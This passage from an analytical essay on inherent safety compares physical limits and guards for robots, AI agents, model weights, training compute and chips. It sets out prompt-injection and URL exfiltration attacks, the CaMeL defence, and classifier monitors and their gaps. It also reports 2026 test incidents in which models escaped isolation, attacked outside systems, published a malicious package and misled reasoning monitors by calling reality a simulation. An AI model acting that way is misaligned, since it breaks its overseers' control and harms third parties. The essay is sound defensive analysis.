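Only the lowest speed meets the limit. To meet it at 1.5 metres per second, the guard could miss no more than 3.3 percent, but it can't recognise 5 percent, so no improvement in its reliability would be enough. The bound wouldn't be enough on its own either, because without a guard the robot would break 1.6 shins a year even at 1 metre per second.

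Before calculating an average, the designer should check the worst injury that a single guard failure could cause. The tests indicated that a child hit at 3.1 metres per second has about an even chance of a serious chest injury. That ought to rule out the speed, however rarely the guard fails. The designer also has to allow for the person's own speed and for injuries from falls.

Industrial standards already use a version of this trade-off. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* explains that how reliable a guard must be depends on how severe and probable the harm is, so a bound that reduces the severity can justify a less reliable guard. This is why ISO 10218 accepts performance level b for its weak Class I robots. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that since September 2026, manufacturers who follow the standard have been presumed to comply with the parts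 of the EU's Machinery Directive that it covers.

Level b allows up to 100 dangerous failures in ten million hours, about 23 times the 4.43 that the standard allows a stronger robot with a single channel. Yearly harm stays the same only if each failure does about a twenty-third as much harm. That is plausible for clamping. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that a Class I robot's 50 newtons, pressing on half a square centimetre, produce 100 newtons per square centimetre, below the pain threshold used for any part of the body.

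Relying on a physical limit isn't plausible if the robot holds a blade. The company installing the robot then needs a better guard, and adding a good stop to the tool isn't enough to provide one. Ferraro and colleagues show that if a safe stop depends on both a level b robot and a level c tool working, the whole function reaches only level b.

A physical bound is much easier to test than the share of hazards a guard fails to detect. Testers can switch the guard off and measure how hard the machine hits. Engineers at EBR-II took the same approach when they switched off their reactor's automatic shutdown.

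## Removing capability from software instead of guarding it

A program has no mass or motor, so nobody can switch off its guards and measure the force of its impact. The harm it can do depends mostly on what its owner connects it to. A language model that can only print text on a screen may mislead the reader. If the owner gives it a company's email account, bank login and the power to run commands on the company's servers, one bad decision can empty the bank account or delete the files.

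The choice between bounds and guards matters most for agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. A capability limit restricts what an agent can do, not what it is told or inclined to do. Besides trying to remove knowledge from the model, an owner can limit what the agent can reach, what it can do with what it reads, or whether it acts at all.

The owner of a software assistant that handles email can limit its reach by denying it access to her bank account and the company's files. She can let it read messages from strangers but prevent their contents from determining what it does next. Or she can have it draft replies and send them herself. Each limit makes the assistant less useful, just as a weak motor leaves a robot arm unable to lift a car door.

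### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege two years before Kletz's lecture at Widnes. Under this principle, every user and every program should work with the fewest permissions that the job requires. A program that displays a calendar, for example, needs permission to read the entries but not to delete them. If it has only read permission, it can't delete the entries even if it has a fault or an attacker takes it over. As with keeping a small stock of chemicals, the engineer doesn't have to foresee what will go wrong to limit the damage.

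The paper also warns, in a passage that *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes, that even in systems designed for security, flaws "provide paths that circumvent the intended access constraints", and that nobody had a complete method for excluding them from large systems. Such flaws can defeat a permission because other software has to enforce it, but they can't defeat a physical limit such as the small size of a motor.

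### Inherent safety in machine learning

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) was an early attempt to apply inherent safety to programs that learn from data. Varshney was concerned that a model might learn a quirk of its training data. Suppose a model for diagnosing pneumonia learns that scans from one hospital's portable machine usually show sick patients. It will score well until it is used at a hospital that does routine checks with the same kind of machine. Varshney proposed using models simple enough for people to read and find such quirks, and leaving out any variable that doesn't cause the outcome. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) added that explaining a complex model afterwards isn't inherently safe design, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses.

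Making a model readable is a narrower idea than Kletz's, because it may reduce the number of mistakes but not the damage each one does. Preventing the model from refusing treatment unless a doctor agrees would be closer to storing a hazardous chemical in a smaller tank, since both limit the damage a mistake can do.

Varshney also discussed models that decline to answer when their confidence is low and pass the case to a person. He classed this as "safe fail", along with fuses and safety valves. He noted that a model's confidence means very little where it had few or no training examples, so it may still answer when declining matters most. He recommended sending rare combinations of features to a person whatever the model's confidence.

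Three years later, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the same four strategies to self-driving cars. It described inherently safe AI as still far off and focused instead on safe failure and safety margins.

### Kletz's principles applied to an agent

Limits on what an agent can reach fit Kletz's principles better than readable models do.

| Principle | In a chemical plant | For a software agent |
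|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Store less of a toxic intermediate | Give it fewer files, passwords and permissions |
| Substitute | Use a material that can't burn | Replace a tool that runs any command with one that does a single job |
| Moderate | Dilute the chemical | Let it work on a copy of the database, or draft emails without sending them |
| Limit effects | Move the offices away from the process | Run it on a separate machine with no route to other networks |
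| Simplify | Make valves that fit only one way round | Offer a short list of permitted actions |

Spending limits are the closest software equivalent to physical limits. An agent that shops with a prepaid card holding £50 and no overdraft can't lose more than £50, even if it chooses badly and nobody notices in time.

An agent that holds one password instead of a hundred may be just as dangerous if that one gives access to everything, whereas a plant that stores a hundredth as much methyl isocyanate can release only a hundredth as much. A thief can also copy a password any number of times. Minimising secrets works only if each one gives access to very little, or if the agent holds none.

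Permissions can also lead to other permissions. An agent with access to one computer may find a password there for a second, whereas a chemical in one tank doesn't get into a locked tank across the site. A list of what the agent's owner granted can therefore badly understate what the agent can reach.

The last difference is that software limits can disappear more easily than physical ones. Fitting a bigger motor to a robot takes a mechanic and some time, but one wrong setting can connect an isolated program to the internet without anyone noticing. A computer with no network hardware does have a physical limit, because no software command can make it send a message over a network.

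### How CaMeL handles an email

Restricting an agent's permissions doesn't help much when it needs them to do its job. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, and its language model receives both those messages and its owner's instructions as text. A sentence planted in a message can therefore work as a command, which engineers call prompt injection.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 to stop such text from choosing an agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL builds on a pattern of two language models that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

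Suppose that a user writes, "Send Priya the report she asked for. Her address and the name of the file are in yesterday's meeting notes." CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request, but not the notes, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program opens the notes, extracts an address and a file name, fetches the file and sends it.
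2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. Only the interpreter can operate the email and file tools.
3. When the program needs the address and the file name, the interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which returns the two values.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy that somebody wrote in advance.

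Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The quarantined model may treat the line as a real instruction, but it can't forward anything. The privileged model wrote the program before the assistant opened the notes, and the program has no step that forwards the inbox, so the attack fails even if nothing detects that the line is malicious.

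A cleverer attacker changes Priya's address in the notes without changing the plan. Willison's pattern alone would send the report to the attacker, because the program still runs as written. CaMeL's labels are meant to prevent this. If the policy allows a file to go only to people who already have permission to read it, the interpreter blocks the email because the attacker lacks that permission.

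This check is a guard, because it has to work every time the program tries to send something. But it is much simpler than a guard that looks for bad intentions, since it only compares a label with a rule. Because it enforces only that rule, the wrong document still goes out if the attacker changes the file name to another document that Priya may read. And if Priya doesn't yet have permission to read the right one, the interpreter has to refuse a legitimate request or interrupt the user to ask.

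### Benchmark scores and lost usefulness

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended system completed 84 percent. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks.

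That is a small loss for an assistant that handles confidential files, but the average doesn't show which tasks suffer. The design is least suited to tasks where the agent must read something before it can decide what to do. A person could reasonably ask a human assistant to "do whatever my manager's email asks," but CaMeL's planner can't see the email, and letting the email determine the actions would allow the prompt injection that the design is meant to prevent.

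*CaMeLoT* later extended this approach with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. A rule might forbid sending email after the program has opened the payroll file. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to groups of agents that pass work to one another, where one planted instruction could otherwise spread through the group. Each agent treats what arrives through its tools as untrusted data, even if it comes from another agent. The paper predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. This is plausible for tasks that failed because the planner wrote a poor program, but better planning won't help where the plan depends on a message the planner isn't allowed to read.

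### A restriction on web addresses

A much smaller limit deals with one common way of stealing data. An attacker plants an instruction for an assistant to add private information to the end of a web address and open that address. The attacker owns the website, so the information appears in its visit logs.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted Claude's page-fetching tool so that it can't open addresses Claude composes. Willison (2025) considered this the most protective of the tool's available restrictions because it makes the usual form of the attack impossible. In the ordinary Claude chat, the tool opens only addresses the user typed or the companion search tool returned.

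Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in this design and used it to extract private information. The restriction is still worth having, since it blocks the simple attack without requiring a judgment about anyone's intentions. But its designers had to think of every way an address could carry information, and they missed one.

### Classifiers as guards

The more familiar protection is a classifier, a model trained to label text or actions as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that monitors models during testing. If a model aggressively probes the boundary of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

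Guards of this kind have a large advantage over a robot's collision reflex because software can delay an action until the classifier has finished, whereas an arm 4 milliseconds from its peak force cannot be made to wait. The difficulty is that the classifier has to recognize harmful actions, including kinds that its designers never imagined.

Anthropic tested several guards against three incidents from 2026 in which its models had broken into outside systems. The cyberattack classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have blocked two. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would also have caught two. They missed the worst incident because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. A light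 curtain doesn't have this weakness because it detects an arm by the light the arm blocks.

Even if the three incidents were independent trials, a guard that stopped all of them could still miss up to 63 percent of similar cases, at 95 percent confidence (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also chose the test cases because they had already happened, so the results are weak evidence of how the guard would handle new kinds of incidents.

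An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose that a classifier misses 1 percent of malicious instructions and that each new wording has an independent chance of getting through. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Rewording the line in the meeting notes 300 times doesn't add a forwarding step to CaMeL's program.

However, CaMeL mainly addresses instructions that come from outside. In Anthropic's three incidents, the models chose harmful actions while working on their assigned tasks, without anyone planting instructions. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan, and only the policy can stop a harmful one. A classifier can watch for harm from either source, which is a reason to use both CaMeL and a classifier for an agent with wide permissions.

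### Systems that predict but don't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and colleagues propose a more drastic limit in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They fear that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves, so they want developers to build a system that isn't an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals to pursue. It would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a drug will lower blood pressure, it might estimate a 30 percent chance, and a person would decide whether to run a trial.

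Such a system could still do harm through its answers. A correct explanation of how to make a poison is dangerous even if the system has no access to a laboratory. The design is meant to remove only the system's own pursuit of a goal.

But a good predictor needs little added to become an agent. Someone can write a short program that asks it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, reports the result back and asks again. That program takes an afternoon to write, while the predictor may take years to build. There is also plenty of demand for such agents, because many customers would rather have the work done than receive advice about it.

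One reply is that somebody still has to write the loop and connect it to email, money or machines. A laboratory that keeps its predictor disconnected has removed a hazard from its own building, just as a powerful motor can't hit anyone until somebody attaches an arm to it. This works only as long as the laboratory controls who can use the predictor and for what.

Because other people may build agents anyway, Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for those agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and the system would block the action if the chance was too high. Used this way, Scientist AI is a guard, and harms that it doesn't foresee get through. The threshold also has to account for how many actions the agent takes. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, an average of ten actions a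 year will cause harm, even if every estimate is correct.

The proposal is most convincing for scientific questions, where a person would check the answer and run the experiment anyway. It is less convincing for booking travel or repairing software, where acting is most of what the product does.

### Models that reached live systems in 2026

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could carry out a cyberattack. They usually give it a puzzle, such as retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and switch off some of its normal safeguards to see what it can do. In 2026 several models went beyond the simulation and acted on real systems. Internet access differed in each set of tests.

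| Tests | Internet connection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Controls meant to isolate the models | Models got round the controls and compromised outside systems |
| Anthropic | Meant to be off, but left on by mistake | Four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Deliberately on | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs |

OpenAI's models compromised parts of its research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

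In Anthropic's four incidents, the company told its models that they had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic had therefore described a capability limit that did not exist. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

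The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a monitor would have had far more time to respond than a robot's reflex has. Finding the incidents afterwards was harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, then widened the search to 481 million and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That is almost certainly right, since the models could reach the systems they attacked only through the internet. Testers can easily check for this mistake by trying to open an outside website before each run.

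The UK institute's tests also involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the institute normally allowed internet access in such tests at the time, but no longer does. The old practice is hard to defend, because 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) went beyond what the testers had authorized.

### Cutting the connection

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a milder group of cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, exploited a basic software flaw, and bypassed limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but turned off live internet access for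 all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could control its agents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) notes that some of the cases came from Anthropic's ordinary internal use, which a limit on evaluations doesn't cover.

OpenAI had started tightening its controls earlier. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In October it stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

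The company then set its strongest models to attack the new boundary, a sensible test, like crashing a robot into a dummy before letting it near people. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. These flaws bear out Saltzer and Schroeder's warning, since engineers had built the environment specifically to contain models. OpenAI resumed training with stronger defences.

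OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes active safeguards that back up the limit. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. A central control can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent making ten requests a second could send another 350 in that time, so the control is more useful for stopping an attack that takes hours than for preventing a single harmful message.

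Isolation is expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* says meeting the stricter requirements took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. Models also have to learn to use websites, and OpenAI's solution is to build an offline environment where they can practise.

Practising only offline, on imitation websites, might make a model more likely to mistake the real internet for a simulation, though nobody has shown that this happens. Claude Mythos 5 made that mistake in Anthropic's worst incident, when it kept writing that the real internet was a simulation despite good evidence that it wasn't.

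The cut-off also ends when customers start using the model, because an agent that books flights or researches a market needs the live web. Anthropic simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident to see how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways in about 30 percent. Anthropic doesn't expect such behaviour in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack. Its released models also run with classifiers that were switched off in the tests. But once a customer's agent is online, other people's safety depends on those classifiers, the model's own behaviour and whatever permissions the customer has withheld.

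## Why limits on software last less long than physical ones

A customer who has withheld a permission from an agent can grant it again in seconds, whereas a weak robot stays weak until somebody fits a bigger motor. The gap widens with the number of machines. The cost of lifting a limit is roughly

total cost = D + nc

where D is the cost of working out how to do it, n is the number of machines and c is the cost of changing each one.

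Starship has about 2,700 delivery robots. If a stronger motor costs £200 and takes an hour to fit, upgrading them all would cost £540,000 in parts and take 2,700 hours of work, about a year and a half for one mechanic. For a software limit, the cost per robot, c, is close to zero, so an update that works on one robot can reach the rest of the fleet overnight.

D can still be large for a software limit. A speed limit protected by good cryptography may be harder to lift on a single robot than a small motor is to replace. But a software limit can fail everywhere at once, through an update, a copied file, or a better method that lets people do more within the same limit.

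### Limits that makers and owners removed

DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, introduced geofencing in 2013. The drone compared its GPS position with a map and would not enter restricted airspace, although owners with verified accounts could unlock some areas (Fortune, 2015). Only the software kept the drones out, since their motors and batteries could always carry them over an airport. On 13 January 2025 DJI turned its no-fly zones in the United States into "enhanced warning zones" (DroneDJ, *No more automatic No-Fly Zones*, 2025). The app still shows a warning but no longer stops the flight (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*).

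The limit lasted only until DJI chose to remove it, though the company gave sensible reasons for doing so. Regulators had never required geofencing, and people who already had official approval to fly, including emergency services, still had to wait for DJI to unlock their drones by hand. DJI also says that a similar change in the European Union a year earlier brought no evidence of increased risk. Its claim that the system was only educational is less convincing, since the system had stopped drones from flying.

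Nvidia limited some of its graphics cards for commercial reasons. In early 2021 people were buying the cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and video game players couldn't get them. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the software for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed.

The next month Nvidia accidentally released a version of the software without the limit. It withdrew the file, but copies were already on many other websites, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that a later version restored the limit.

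Nvidia dropped its crypto-mining limiter altogether in 2022, about a month after Ethereum stopped using the kind of mining it restricted. By then miners had found ways around most of the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports a test of one card before and after the update that removed the limiter. The card's mining speed rose from 75 million to 103 million calculations a second, a gain of 37 percent with no change to the hardware.

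Nvidia also sold separate mining cards that had no display outputs. This limit is physical, so a software update can't remove it.

Electric bicycles fall in between, because owners usually have to modify them one at a time. Under European rules, the motor must stop helping at 25 kilometres per hour, and its continuous power can't exceed 250 watts. ZIV (2025), the German bicycle industry's association, warns that cheap kits lift the speed limit on bicycles whose brakes, frames and forks weren't designed for higher speeds. A bicycle doing 45 kilometres per hour has more than three times the kinetic energy of one doing 25.

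Bucsuházy, Vedra and colleagues (2026), in *Users of modified pedelecs*, collected 1,006 interviews in the Czech Republic and found that 10 percent of riders had modified bicycles. These riders had been in more crashes, but they were also younger, rode further and had worse habits with helmets and alcohol, so the survey can't show how much of the difference came from speed.

Police figures look more alarming but are weaker evidence of how common modification is. Cyprus Mail's *Tampered electric bicycles clock triple the legal speed police warn* (2026) reports that police in Nicosia checked 29 electric bicycles in December 2025 and seized 21 for examination, but officers may have picked out the suspicious ones. In the United Kingdom, 31 police forces reported seizing 7,049 bikes, and seizures rose by 83 percent, according to ebiketips' *“No place on our roads and pavements,” says government*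 (2026). That total covers all illegal electric bikes, including some that were never legal.

If the Czech figure is about right, nine in ten riders have kept the limit, even though kits are cheap. DJI's update changed the rule for drones across a whole country. Much of the difference is because each cyclist has to buy a kit, fit it and risk a fine.

A weak motor would hold the speed down even without the software. The power needed to ride on the flat is roughly

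P = 0.3v³ + 8v

with P in watts and v in metres per second. The first term is air resistance and the second is the rolling resistance of a 100-kilogram bicycle and rider. This gives about 156 watts at 25 kilometres per hour and 686 at 45. If the motor could never produce more than 250 watts and the rider added 100, the bicycle would reach only about 35. But the legal figure is a continuous rating, and motors can exceed it for short periods, which riders appreciate on hills.

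### Knowledge in a model's weights

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it and train the model further. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't recall every copy, so a limit on dangerous knowledge has to keep working no matter how other people change the model.

Developers have tried three ways to limit a model. In refusal training, they teach a finished model to decline harmful requests. In unlearning, they try to suppress or scramble the harmful knowledge. In data filtering, they remove the relevant text before training so the model never learns it.

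Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety training as often being a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself, but its effects haven't lasted much longer.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters to keep out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used related but harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous material. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the main training set. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

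The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on the missing kind of text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this, covering about 300 million tokens (pieces of words), which is more than ten times what models protected only after training had withstood.

| Method | What happens to the knowledge | Resistance to further training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | It stays in the weights | Low |
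| Unlearning | Developers try to suppress it | Usually several hundred steps or fewer |
| Data filtering | The model never learns it | At least 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' tests |

Companies can also damage a safeguard by accident, because they often train a published model on their own documents. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models didn't regain any of the missing biology knowledge.

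Three hundred million tokens is still only about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion originally used to train each model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't very much and that a few thousand more steps would cost little. They think finding good text would be harder, since the collection they used, with its test questions, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. Having to find text is more like having to obtain a motor to make a robot stronger. But text, unlike a motor, only has to be collected once, and the retrained model can be copied as easily as the original.

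Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts it never learned if they are supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each, and the models did well. Adding a method that disrupts the model's handling of the topic removed much of this ability, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied facts.

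Someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so the gap matters less for simple facts than for problems that take skill to solve. The gap can even be useful, because a company that keeps a model's weights private could give trusted scientists the model connected to a library of sensitive papers, and give everyone else the same model without the library.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to filter out medicine while preserving biology, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On two sets of medical exam questions, their largest filtered models did about as well as guessing. They saw no noticeable loss in other subjects.

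An ordinary model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation used by the largest filtered model to predict medical text equally well. When whole documents were removed instead, it would need about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, though 1.8 billion parameters is small and medicine is only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering was also ten times more robust to hostile retraining than a leading unlearning method.

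*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers would normally discard as low quality. This is a reason to expect filtering to hurt larger models more. The study didn't look at filtering out dangerous text, so it doesn't show that removing a narrow topic does much harm. But a developer that filters broadly to be safe may lose more performance than tests on small models show.

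O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

Filtering facts out of a model's training data is the closest software equivalent to Kletz's empty tank. The protection lasts as long as the model file is unchanged, and restoring the knowledge takes real work. Filtering doesn't stop another developer from training a model on unfiltered data.

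### A fixed limit on training computation

Governments can avoid judging each model's knowledge by regulating the amount of computation used to train it. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Computation is attractive to regulate because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, which inspectors can measure. But engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation.

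Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, C, and related it to training computation, F:

C = k ln F + b

The number k describes how much extra computation helps, and b describes the quality of the training methods. From three families of models, each trained with its own unchanging recipe, they estimated that k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises and C stays the same, the computation needed falls by a factor of

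exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. Over three years the reduction is 6 × 6 × 6, or 216.

The table starts from a capability that needs exactly 10²⁶ operations when the law takes effect. The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Years since the law took effect | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
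| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

An inspector would almost certainly notice 29,000 chips, but 130 would fit in a single room. After three years, a developer that stays just under the limit can also train a model that would originally have needed about 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

A legislature could compensate by lowering the limit every year, but by the third year it would be regulating anyone with 130 chips, including universities and small companies whose models are far behind the best.

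The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates from the three families ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction a year, which would compound to 125,000-fold over three years. Ho and colleagues got about ninefold a year, or about 729-fold over three years, when they looked only at the models with the best training methods.

They also assumed that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. If so, the lower rows of the table are too pessimistic, and 130 chips may not be enough after three years.

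A fixed limit still slows progress while it is enforced. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone, with computation held constant, would have given about 0.3. Capping computation would therefore have removed nearly half the yearly gain.

Anthropic's figures from December 2026 suggest that the 10²⁶ line is already too high. Co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to a Chinese news report (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Those models fall outside California's definition, although Anthropic remains covered if it has trained any model above the line.

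In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that this is a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Such agreements assume that anyone able to build a dangerous model needs a cluster big enough to monitor. A reply notes that Anthropic said "most" models, so its largest ones may well have used more. That correction is fair, but the threshold still doesn't work, because models below it were also at the frontier.

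### Limits on what training achieves

One response is to limit the result of training instead of the computation used. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A better training method wouldn't loosen this limit, because developers would just reach it sooner.

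Developers may reach such limits quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the view that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently, which a limit on computation would not cover.

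A limit on loss can also become less effective over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems. A developer could stop at the agreed loss and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that the measure can be gamed. For instance, a model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text less well. They support the proposal as one part of a larger scheme but think other ways of slowing development would work better.

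### Physical bounds that erode

Physical limits don't last for ever either. Delivery robots began light and slow, but within a few years companies had built much heavier ones and some states had allowed them on pavements. People bought the new machines instead, so nobody had to lift a limit on the old ones.

For someone walking along that pavement, the result may be much the same as if the old robots had grown heavier. But the change is slower and easier to see coming. A company that replaces a fifth of its fleet each year needs five years to replace all of it, and a 20-kilogram robot stays that weight until it is scrapped. A city can also watch the first heavy robots before deciding whether to allow more. It gets no such warning when a software speed limit is updated, and the same problem arises with a strong robot arm held back only by its program.

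Some limits on software are physical too, such as a computer's lack of network hardware. If a company runs its model only on its own servers, customers can use it but can't retrain the weights. That limit is strong while it lasts, but it would end immediately and permanently if anyone stole or published the weights.

### Limits built into chips

Several researchers want to put limits into the chips that train AI models, since nobody can copy a chip over the internet. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described two versions in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). In one, a chip needs a digitally signed licence and stops working properly when the licence runs out. In the other, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed group of other chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of linked chips, so each group could handle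 smaller jobs but couldn't join a huge cluster.

The licence is an active protective layer, because circuits and code inside the chip have to check it correctly every time. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, objected in 2025 that building kill switches into chips would give hackers a weakness to attack. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, but the objection is reasonable. A flaw in the licensing system could let an attacker switch off a hospital's computers, or let every owner ignore the licence. Nvidia's own mining limit combined hardware and software, and one mistaken release removed it from some cards.

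Restricting the links is more promising if the manufacturer leaves the fast connections out of the chip altogether, because a hacker then has no licence to forge and no switch to find. If the chip has the connections and only software disables them, the limit is no better than the one on the graphics cards.

Even a missing connection between chips matters less as training methods improve. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia made the H800 for China, with slower links than its H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips in 2024, partly by arranging the work so that they had to exchange less data. The slow links presumably held it back less than US officials had hoped. By the figures in the table, a group of 130 chips is far too small today to train a model that needs 10²⁶ operations, but in three years better methods could let it train one just as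 capable.

Any new rule would also fail to cover the chips that companies have already bought, which have no built-in limits and will keep working for years.
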